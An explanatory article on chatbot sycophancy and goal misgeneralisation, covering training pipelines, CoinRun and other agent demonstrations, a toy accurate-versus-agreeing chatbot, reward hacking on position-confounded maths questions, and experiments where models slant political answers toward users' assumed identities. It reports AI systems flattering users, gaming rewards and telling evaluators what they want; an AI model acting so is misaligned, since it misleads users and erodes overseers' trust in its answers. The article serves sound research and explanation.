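# Goal misgeneralisation in chatbots that echo users' stereotypes and assumptions, and how it differs from deliberate sycophancy

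## How chatbots learn to answer people

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce writing from huge collections of text. Their answers often depend on who is asking. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five chatbots to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. Comments on the same piece were more favourable when the user claimed to like it and less favourable when the user claimed to dislike it. Chatbots can also lean towards opinions that a user has never expressed, based only on what sort of person the user seems to be.

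Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The word comes from ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who used false accusations for personal advantage (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*), and it still suggests a motive. Sharma and colleagues' definition includes one, describing a model that "seeks human approval in unwanted ways". Whether a chatbot seeks anything is disputed, so it is more useful to define sycophancy without a motive, as shifting an answer towards a user's stated or implied view, or flattering the user, in a way that makes the answer less accurate or its judgement less fair.

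A chatbot's agreement with a user doesn't show what caused it. The chatbot might agree deliberately, internally representing a better answer but withholding it to win approval. The cause might instead be goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but acts as if it had learned a goal its developers did not intend, or it might be neither of these. These possibilities are hard to tell apart, and the difficulty starts with how developers train chatbots.

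### Learning from text

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network predicts which token comes next at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to reduce the error. Türkoğlu (2026) gives a plain account of this stage in *Large Language Models*.

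Most of the text comes from the web. Companies publish little about their own collections, but *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that 85.3% of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Developers typically add computer code, books, academic papers and encyclopaedias. Whatever is common or rare in the text is likewise common or rare in the model's output.

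A network predicts text better if it learns how opinions vary with the writer and setting, as well as grammar and facts. For example, a letter to a rural newspaper about petrol prices tends to continue differently from a comment on a climate campaign's website. Pretraining therefore favours learning associations between kinds of people and kinds of opinion, whether or not those associations are fair. Türkoğlu cites a warning by Bender and colleagues that web text over-represents already dominant views, and that models could repeat or amplify its biases.

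A base model can already serve as a crude chatbot. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that a developer can give the model a dialogue between a user and an assistant, with the real user's question as the user's turn, and let the model fill in the assistant's turn. The model produces whatever such a character would plausibly say next. Plausible replies are often true, but pretraining optimises only for plausibility.

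### Learning from examples and preferences

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the network on prompts paired with good answers written by people or existing models. Paid labellers wrote the answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. From these examples, the network learns to respond like an assistant, which includes answering the question, keeping to the format and stopping when it has finished. But the examples are expensive to write, and they don't show which of two decent answers people would prefer.

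Raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a score. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters can be few and far from typical. According to Türkoğlu, InstructGPT relied on about 40 labellers, most of them English speakers.

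The score now usually combines several criteria. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, lists some of the criteria OpenAI uses: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Another language model can replace the human raters. Developers can also skip the preference model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation.

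One common training procedure is GRPO, which Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use to train a small model in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a judge scores each answer. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four answers to a question about carbon taxes score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the adjusted scores are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the top answer more likely and the bottom one less likely, while the middle two give no push either way.

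The chatbot's training uses only the score each answer receives. If an answer that scored 6 was accurate, well organised and flattering to the user's opinion, the update strengthens whatever in the network produced it, but the score doesn't show which of those qualities earned it. This matters more because Sharma and colleagues found that agreeing with the user somewhat improves an answer's chances of scoring well.

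Some newer training methods don't use raters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that Türkoğlu describes, was trained with automatic checks that rewarded correct final answers and use of the required format. This works well for mathematics, but there is no answer key for questions such as whether a government should tax carbon, so a person or another model still has to judge the responses.

The balance between the stages has also changed. For the largest InstructGPT-era models, pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (a unit that multiplies processing speed by time), compared with 4.9 for fine-tuning on examples and 60 for reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that the later stages grew substantially across the industry during 2025. The order has stayed the same. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as pretrained on large datasets and then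 extensively post-trained to make it an effective assistant with the values in a document the company calls a constitution.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that by helpfulness they do not mean "pleasing the user", and that Claude should avoid being sycophantic. They also admit that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. Claude's developer, at least, did not set out to build a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear.

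### What a chatbot can know about a user

The obvious source of information about a user is their message. They may state an opinion outright, and even if they do not, the topic, vocabulary and spelling can hint at their age, education or country. The earlier conversation provides more information, sometimes a great deal.

Many chatbots also keep a profile or memory between conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what ChatGPT may draw on, depending on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can ask it to remember something, but they don't have to. OpenAI says that since April 2025 ChatGPT has also compiled memories in the background from a user's chat history.

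None of this has to change the model's weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study a set-up that they describe as common among deployed assistants. The software places a description of the user, or earlier conversation, before the new question, and the model processes it all as one text. It processes each token using information from the other tokens around it, so a line about the user can affect the answer even if it is irrelevant to the question.

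In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a study chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. Two models then inferred each person's political views from the record, and the participants rated the results. GPT 4.1 Mini's understanding was rated at least somewhat accurate by 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 45%. The sample was small and mostly of student age, but the results suggest that a chatbot can often infer a user's politics usefully from ordinary use, though it also gets many people wrong. An assumed view is an opinion that a chatbot attributes to a user who has not stated it.

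### One pair of questions, four users

A single example will make the distinctions easier to keep hold of. A user asks a chatbot whether a carbon tax lowers emissions, and whether there should be one. The user may be any of four people:

- (a) someone who gives no information beyond the questions;
- (b) someone who states no opinion but has a stored profile reading "retired, rural, churchgoing";
- (c) someone who states an opinion, such as "I think carbon taxes are useless";
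- (d) someone who states a stereotype about the tax's supporters, such as "the people who want this are rich city types who never have to drive anywhere".

Claims about whether carbon pricing cuts emissions can be checked against evidence. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, pooled 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes, including both taxes and markets in emission permits. Emissions fell by a statistically significant amount under 17 of the schemes. The average cut was 10.4%, or 6.8% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. For British Columbia's carbon tax, the estimate was 5.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% to 9.6%. Researchers still debate the size of the effect, and one earlier review put it at 2% or less. Even so, a chatbot that tells the rural retiree "carbon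 taxes do nothing" has given a false answer.

A chatbot can have a similar effect without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. It might tell one user about British Columbia's 5.4% and another about the 21% at the top of the range across schemes. Both figures would be accurate, but the two users would come away with different ideas of what carbon pricing achieves.

Whether there *should* be a carbon tax depends on how a person weighs fuel bills against the climate, among other things. Informed people disagree, and neither a reply in favour nor a reply against is false. The fault is that the chatbot tells the retiree that the case against the tax is stronger, and tells somebody else that the case for it is stronger. This can't be detected from just one of those conversations, so a researcher has to keep the question the same, vary what the chatbot knows about the user,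 and compare the answers. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with memory, makes a similar distinction between fact-level and value-level sycophancy.

Some adaptation to the user is helpful. A retired person in the country may well want to know what the tax would do to heating and petrol costs, so an answer that covers this is better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accordingly count only *inappropriate* agreement, where a chatbot endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Batzner and colleagues complain that the field has no clear boundary between sycophancy and personalisation. A rough boundary for this example is that a user's circumstances may affect which facts the chatbot brings up, but should not affect what it says the evidence shows or which side of a contested question it favours.

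"Echoing stereotypes" is ambiguous because the stereotype can come from the chatbot or the user. With the churchgoing retiree, the chatbot supplies it. It assumes from three words in a profile that the retiree opposes the tax, and slants its answer to match. The guess may be wrong, and the retiree may never learn that the chatbot made it. With the user who complains about rich city types, the stereotype is already in the message, and the chatbot repeats it or builds on it, perhaps by explaining why wealthy urbanites are indifferent to petrol prices. It can do this without guessing who the user is. The slanted answer harms the person asking, while the repeated stereotype misrepresents people who are not in the conversation.

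### Three possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the chatbot has learned a goal. On this account, training rewarded answers that people liked, and the network came to pursue the user's agreement or approval, using its other abilities to get it. Such a chatbot would adjust its answer both for the retiree and for the user who calls carbon taxes useless, because it could please either of them by doing so. Goal misgeneralisation and deliberate sycophancy both fit this explanation, but deliberate sycophancy also requires that the system represent a better answer and represent agreement as a means to approval.

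Alternatively, the chatbot may be treating the user's words as evidence. People who state a view on a factual matter are sometimes right, so it is sensible to give their view some weight, though Sharma and colleagues describe the question of how far a model should do so as nuanced. A chatbot that moves towards the view of the user who thinks carbon taxes are useless may have made an ordinary inference but given that view too much weight. This explanation fits the retiree's case less well, because going to church has no bearing on emissions in British Columbia. At most, a profile hints at which considerations the user would find relevant.

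A chatbot's agreement with users may also be a learned pattern with no goal behind it. If replies in the training text often share the outlook of the remarks they follow, and certain opinions often appear alongside certain kinds of people, then a network that produces likely continuations of text will give agreeable and stereotyped answers without aiming at anything. Anthropic's persona account, which describes the assistant as a character that pretraining makes available and later training refines, can be read this way, since the character might simply be agreeable. But Anthropic also considers it reasonable to speak of the character's goals, and leaves open whether later training gives the underlying system further goals of its own, so the account is also compatible with a learned goal.

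## What goal misgeneralisation is and how it is shown

The idea of goal misgeneralisation comes from research on agents, programs that choose actions in a game or simulation, and many of the clearest demonstrations still involve them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by touching a coin, which earns 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

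The reward was correct, because the agent earned points for touching the coin and never for reaching the wall. But the two always went together in training, so nothing in the agent's experience distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Moving the coin created a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use.

### Two definitions

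Langosco and colleagues' definition covers agents that learn by reinforcement learning. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise something other than the reward it trained on. An agent can also earn low reward by flailing about, so the definition needs a test for goal-directed action. Theirs compares two explanations of the path the agent takes, written τ. Either the path comes from something pursuing a reward function R, or it comes from a "device" d, which follows a rule for acting without optimising anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the candidates:

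- p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R), summed over the possible reward functions
- p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × p(d), summed over the possible devices

If reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average, the agent's goal has misgeneralised. Langosco and colleagues could calculate both values in a small grid world where each possible goal was a single square. One path led reliably to the square where the goal had been in training, and the probability that a goal-directed agent had produced it was 0.9999. For a path that got stuck when the starting square changed, the probability was 0.067. They acknowledge that these values are impossible to compute in large environments, so for CoinRun they proposed a goal that matched the agent's behaviour.

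The name "goal misgeneralisation" comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The paper's definition applies to any learning system, so it covers chatbots, which learn from text and worked examples as well as from rewards. Under this definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task but behaves in a way that fits some other goal instead of the intended one.

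Shah and colleagues admit that "capable" is hard to define for a neural network. They provisionally call a system capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning can mean a better prompt or a little extra training. A system's behaviour fits a goal if an observer can view its untuned behaviour as doing that task well. Training goals fit the behaviour in training, and test goals fit it in the new setting. For the CoinRun agent, "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were both training goals, but only "reach the end" was a test goal.

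Shah and colleagues state that a model can show goal misgeneralisation without an internal representation of a goal or any "desire" to pursue one. A goal in this sense is a description of behaviour, and philosophers dispute whether attributing goals to such systems ever does more than describe what they do.

The two definitions classify a system differently when it can no longer do the intended task but competently does another. For example, a chatbot working in a language it knows poorly might be unable to judge whether a claim about carbon taxes is true, but still able to recognise the user's opinion and repeat it. Applied to chatbots, Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralisation, while Shah and colleagues' would count it as a failure of capability, because the chatbot couldn't have given the better answer. Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful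 for studying sycophancy because it requires researchers to show that the chatbot could have done better.

### What a demonstration has to show

Shah and colleagues set three conditions for their examples. The system should behave well in training and then badly in the new setting, with no further training in between. It should clearly keep some of its abilities. It should also have an attributable goal, meaning a non-trivial task on which its behaviour in the new setting scores close to the maximum.

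One of their cases meets all three rather well. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. In training it often shared the world with an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then swapped in an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and being penalised, and did far worse than if it had moved randomly. Its inputs included its own past reward, so it had the information it needed to stop. It still steered expertly around obstacles, and "follow your partner" describes its behaviour almost perfectly. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it showed capability misgeneralisation, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent.

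The researchers found this failure in an existing agent that nobody had built to fail, so it is better evidence than most examples. It is also the early example most similar to sycophancy, because the agent had learned to rely on a companion who was always right.

A second example used a language model and no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3. Each sum had exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for both values before answering. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?" and correctly answered 8 only after the user responded. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as querying the user at least once before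 answering. Gopher still did the arithmetic correctly, so the second condition holds. The case for attributing a goal is weaker here than in the sphere world, because a model that only copied the pattern of the ten examples would behave the same way.

Shah and colleagues offer their last case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation. Someone asked OpenAI's InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and it replied with detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training contained few harmful questions. On harmless ones, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the question is harmless" would have earned the same reward. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case, InstructGPT had learned the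 behaviour they rewarded, and its goal had not misgeneralised. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some labellers favoured the harmful answer to such questions and others did not. Shah and colleagues left open which explanation was right. The answer alone can't show this, because it depends on how people rated similar answers in training. The same is true of a chatbot's agreement with its users.

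### A toy case with two rules

In an invented example, a user in each of 1,000 training conversations asks a factual question and implies an answer that happens to be right. Each correct reply earns one point, so a chatbot could earn every point by following either of two rules, "be accurate" or "match the user". Once the chatbot is in use, 300 of the next 1,000 users imply something false, and the two rules lead to different replies for those users.

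| Rule | Score in training | Score in use | Score on the 300 mistaken users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Match the user | 1,000 | 700 | 0 |

The training score does not favour either rule. If the chatbot learned to match the user even though it could have answered the 300 questions correctly, this is goal misgeneralisation. The overall score of 700 would not reveal the failure, because a merely careless chatbot might also score 700. It shows only when someone separately scores the answers given to mistaken users.

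Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this point. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. A training method that does not favour any one of several equally capable agents may then produce one that pursues the unintended objective in other situations. They apply the result to question answering, where the two objectives are "give the honest answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would judge correct". A system may learn the second even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as the evaluator would make one in some situation outside it. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not estimate how often. Real training methods do favour some agents over others, since some rules are easier for a network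 to learn.

An experiment with language models comes close to the toy case. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to train ten models on these questions. Training rewarded only correct answers, but always picking A earned as much as solving the problems. On 135 new problems with the options shuffled, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and scored about 26%, roughly chance. The same model scored about 67% when trained on shuffled options instead. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the ambiguity alone did not determine the outcome.

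Some of the models that picked A could still do the maths. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached the right result in its written reasoning but chose the wrong option on 19% of problems by a strict numerical check, and on 66% according to another language model acting as judge. The two measures differ widely, but both figures are far above those for the model trained on shuffled options (0% and 6%). "Pick A" is barely a goal, but it outweighed other tendencies in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a single question with one harmful option and one honest one, that model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B.

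### Specification gaming and plain incompetence

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 users in training had been wrong, and that the raters had rewarded agreement with them anyway. "Match the user" would still score 1,000, but "be accurate" would score only 900. A chatbot that learned to agree would then have learned what its feedback rewarded. This is specification gaming, in which the feedback itself rewards the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it goal misspecification and gives an example from question answering, where feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers right more often.

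Langosco and colleagues distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the bad behaviour with the feedback used in training. Specification gaming scores well, because the feedback rewards the behaviour, while goal misgeneralisation scores badly. The chatbot in the first version of the toy case loses 300 points by the developers' own measure, so its failure is goal misgeneralisation. Friedl and colleagues show that the difference also affects what training can be expected to produce. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent ends up giving the evaluator's answers. If the evaluator makes none but the feedback is ambiguous, that outcome is only one of the possibilities.

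In capability misgeneralisation, neither rule fits the chatbot's replies to the 300 mistaken users. The replies might be garbled, or a mix of right answers, the users' answers and other errors. More skill would help here, but it may not help a system with the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then rating them. Better predictions would make this system less clumsy, but would also make it pursue the wrong outcome more effectively if its ratings were systematically biased.

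The last two can be hard to tell apart. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, discusses a skin-cancer classifier that tended to label a growth malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. The classifier could equally be described as good at detecting rulers or, on more varied photographs, bad at detecting cancer. The boundary with specification gaming is clearer in principle, but a chatbot may have been trained on feedback that was wrong on some questions and ambiguous on others, so both failures could contribute to the same habit.

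### Which goal a system learns

Neither definition predicts which of several equally rewarded goals a system will acquire. Langosco and colleagues expected systems to favour goals that rely on simpler features or are achieved more often. In one of their mazes, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the agent was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. In training, it had collected keys more often than it had opened chests, and collecting a key had nearly always led to a reward.

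The learned goal can also lie between the intended one and the worst alternative. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Monsters were almost always present during its 25-step training episodes. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, so it gathered fewer apples, though it did not ignore them altogether. A chatbot might similarly follow some mistaken users and correct others, in which case neither rule in the toy example would describe it exactly.

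A system's starting tendencies also matter. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised model that behaves as a mixture of fixed rules and changes only their weights in training. The weights of rules that score below the best shrink towards zero. Among rules tied for the best score, whichever started with more weight keeps growing relative to the others for as long as training continues. Suppose the toy chatbot starts with a weight of 0.5 on matching the user, 0.3 on accuracy and 0.2 on some worse rule. Training shrinks the third weight, and the ratio of the first to the second rises above its starting value of 5 to 3, even though those two rules earn identical rewards. For a chatbot, the starting weights would come from pretraining and the worked examples. A real network can also change the rules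 themselves, so the analysis gives a reason to expect this effect but does not measure its size.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model to fit the idealisation. It learned two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded the model only for correct answers to A-labelled questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same apart from the label, so the model still had the knowledge but had stopped answering as Bob.

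In the largest study of this so far, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the rest trained on one and then another. The researchers then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, with both objects in the maze. They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of the agent reaching object X before object Y as 1/(1 + e^−(X's score − Y's score)), so an object scoring one point higher has a 73% chance of being reached first. With scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the model correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents had largely consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together in training, even though nothing in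 training required this.

Those preferences depended on the whole course of training. Agents often still favoured a feature from the first stage to some extent after the second, even when the second goal lacked it. If both goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new. The order of the stages had a fairly small effect, since a predictive model that ignored order did almost as well as one that included it. Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So even for simple objects in mazes, nobody has a rule that predicts which feature an agent will prefer across different set-ups. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and a single run for each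 agent, and this set-up is very different from a chatbot.

### More varied training

When two goals always lead to the same behaviour in training, the natural remedy is to add situations where they lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

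Other tasks need more training examples that distinguish the intended goal from its rival. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels in which the two goals called for different actions. In two of their three environments, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralisation until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to avoid it.

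They also explain why a few such cases may not be enough. Training stops close to a perfect score but never reaches it. If 20 of the 1,000 users in the toy case were wrong, "match the user" would score 980. That bad rule could survive if training accepted any score within 3% of the best possible. With 100 mistaken users, it would score 900 and fail.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for the revealing cases deliberately. An agent's regret in a situation is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets. In the toy case, a chatbot that matches the user has a regret of 0 with a user who is right and 1 with a user who is wrong. A second program searches for situations with high regret and feeds them back into training, so mistaken users come up increasingly often until the chatbot stops agreeing with them. The researchers prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal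 misgeneralisation across all the situations the program can choose from. Their practical versions usually beat ordinary training. In one maze, the practical versions succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing, while ordinary training needed about 10%, but they still failed when such levels were rarer. In the maze with keys and chests, where the program had to estimate the best achievable reward from experience, one version did worse than ordinary training.

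The method also assumes that the feedback is right in the revealing cases. That is easy to arrange when the software records where the cheese is. For a chatbot, the rater has to recognise that the user is mistaken, and on many questions the rater may share the mistake. Shah and colleagues add that developers must anticipate which features of training will later change, and that there are always far too many candidates to vary them all.

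Adding variety late may repair only part of the problem. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps with the answer options shuffled. Several models then solved maths problems normally again, but two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still chose option A on about 84% of questions about subjects such as biology and management. A developer who tested such a model only on the kind of question used for the repair could easily conclude that it no longer favoured option A.

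### Several goals fit the same behaviour

Sceptics can object that each of these demonstrations depends on an observer choosing which goal to attribute to the agent, and that some other goal would also have fitted its behaviour. CoinRun shows that this is a real problem. Langosco and colleagues describe their agent as moving right, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that went to the coin's original location. The agent might also have been heading for the wall, and in an ordinary level all three goals would produce the same run.

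Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, past where the coin used to lie. This result fits "move right" but not the other two explanations. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value to standing beside the wall, so there is more than one answer to what the system had learned.

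Such tests can rule out some candidate goals, but they can't narrow the list to one. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the published examples were sparse and open to interpretation, and that they established only behavioural goal misgeneralisation, because nobody could see which goal, if any, the systems had learned. In an interview that Hadshar quotes, Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, also conceded that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal", and added that the system was perhaps just following the wrong heuristic.

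The objection is right about what lies inside these systems, but it doesn't make the choice of goal arbitrary. Attributing a goal is justified when the goal predicts behaviour in situations that weren't used to choose it, rather than fitting only the cases it was chosen to describe. "Move right" predicted behaviour at the permeable wall, and Brown and Young's scores predicted behaviour for pairs of objects left out of the fitting.

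The toy chatbot's score of 700 is compatible with "match the user", "please the user" and "trust anyone who sounds sure". Further conversations could tell these apart. A user who writes "I'm probably wrong, so please correct me" would be pleased by a correction, so a chatbot that still agreed would be matching the user's view rather than seeking approval. A user who states a false view hesitantly would test whether confidence mattered. Each result would rule out some explanations but leave others, such as a goal of pleasing the user on every subject except medicine.

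## Chatbots that adopt the view they assume a user holds

Every user of the toy chatbot implied a view for it to match, but real users often don't. The retired churchgoer, for example, gave no opinion of the carbon tax. If the answer still changes because of who the user is or seems to be, the shift is identity-driven, as opposed to an opinion-driven shift, which is caused by a view the user states.

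In an identity-driven shift, the chatbot infers a trait, such as being conservative, then infers a view that tends to go with it, such as opposition to carbon taxes, and finally moves its answer towards that view. Any of these steps can fail. The chatbot might wrongly assume the retiree is conservative, or guess the retiree's politics correctly and still describe the evidence as it would to anyone else. Most experiments test only some of the steps.

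### Political labels and stated opinions

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of shift directly in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 political dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. American crowdworkers judged which of two responses to each dilemma was further left, and their majority agreed with GPT-4.1's labels on 93.5% of items. GPT-4.1 also turned each dilemma into a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12% after a region tightened its air quality standards.

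Thirteen models then gave an opinion on the news items under four conditions. In the baseline, a model saw only the news item. In the second, it also saw a description of the user's political group, one of nine in the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology of American voters, which runs from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". In the third, it saw a first-person passage instead of the description, in which the user argued for one side. GPT-4.1 had written these passages to reveal nothing about the speaker. The fourth combined a description with a passage. Three language models scored each reply from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The shift is the reply's score minus the baseline score.

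All 13 models moved towards the politics of the group when they saw only the description. The size of the movement varied a great deal. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7, two Chinese models, moved by as much as 9 points to the right for conservative groups and 7 to the left for progressive ones. Most models also moved towards a stated opinion, but they were not the same models in the same order. Fu and colleagues measured each model's susceptibility as the gap between its rightward and leftward shifts:

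| Model | Gap for identity alone | Gap for opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi-K2.5 leaned away from the opinion it had read. Across the 13 models, the Spearman correlation between the two susceptibilities was −0.76, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Thirteen models are too few to establish the order precisely, but a test that used only stated opinions would have rated Kimi-K2.5 as fairly robust. The pattern also counts somewhat against the idea that a single goal of agreeing with users produces both shifts.

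The two signals together moved models less than the sum of their separate effects. Across models, the average size of the combined shift ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. This held even when the opinion was typical of the group. Part of the reason may be that the scale stops at 10, so a model that has already moved a long way has little room to go further.

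The results were most striking when a user's label conflicted with their stated opinion. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 shifted 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, shifted 6.8. Both followed the label over the user's own words, which is hard to explain as an attempt to win that user's approval.

A group description also produced fewer visible signs of slant than a stated opinion did. The judges marked whether a reply treated one position as the only defensible one and whether it left out one side's facts. At baseline, they found the first fault in 18% of replies and the second in 9%. These rates rose to 30% and 20% with a group description, and to 38% and 28% with a stated opinion. A user who has given no opinion is therefore likely to get a slanted reply that looks comparatively balanced, and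 has less reason to suspect the slant.

Giving the chatbot a political persona did not stop the user's signals from shifting its position. In a repeat of the experiment, five of the models played a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona changed a model's starting position, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's signals then moved the model.

### What the political experiment can support

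The main reason for caution is the prompt, which described the model as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". This could reasonably be read as an implied instruction to write for that user, so a model that tailored its analysis may have been following the prompt. The prompt also barred the model from mentioning the user's social category, so the model could not disclose any tailoring to it. Repeating the test with the same background, but with an instruction to keep the verdict independent of it, would help to show whether the model was following an implied instruction or tailors its answers unprompted.

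The descriptions also included details beyond a label. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives mentioned strong support for Donald Trump, restrictive views on abortion and a preference for military strength over diplomacy. A model still had to infer what such voters would think of air quality rules, but it had far more information than the words "retired, rural, churchgoing" would give. The text also described a group of voters rather than one person. This may explain why six of the models shifted less for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for the less extreme Committed Conservatives, since some of their replies discussed the group from outside instead of adopting its outlook.

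Fu and colleagues ruled out the placement of the text as the cause of these effects. The group description normally appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, while the opinion appeared in the user's message. In a check with 30 items, they swapped the positions for two models, testing the effect of identity on one and of opinion on the other, and both effects remained.

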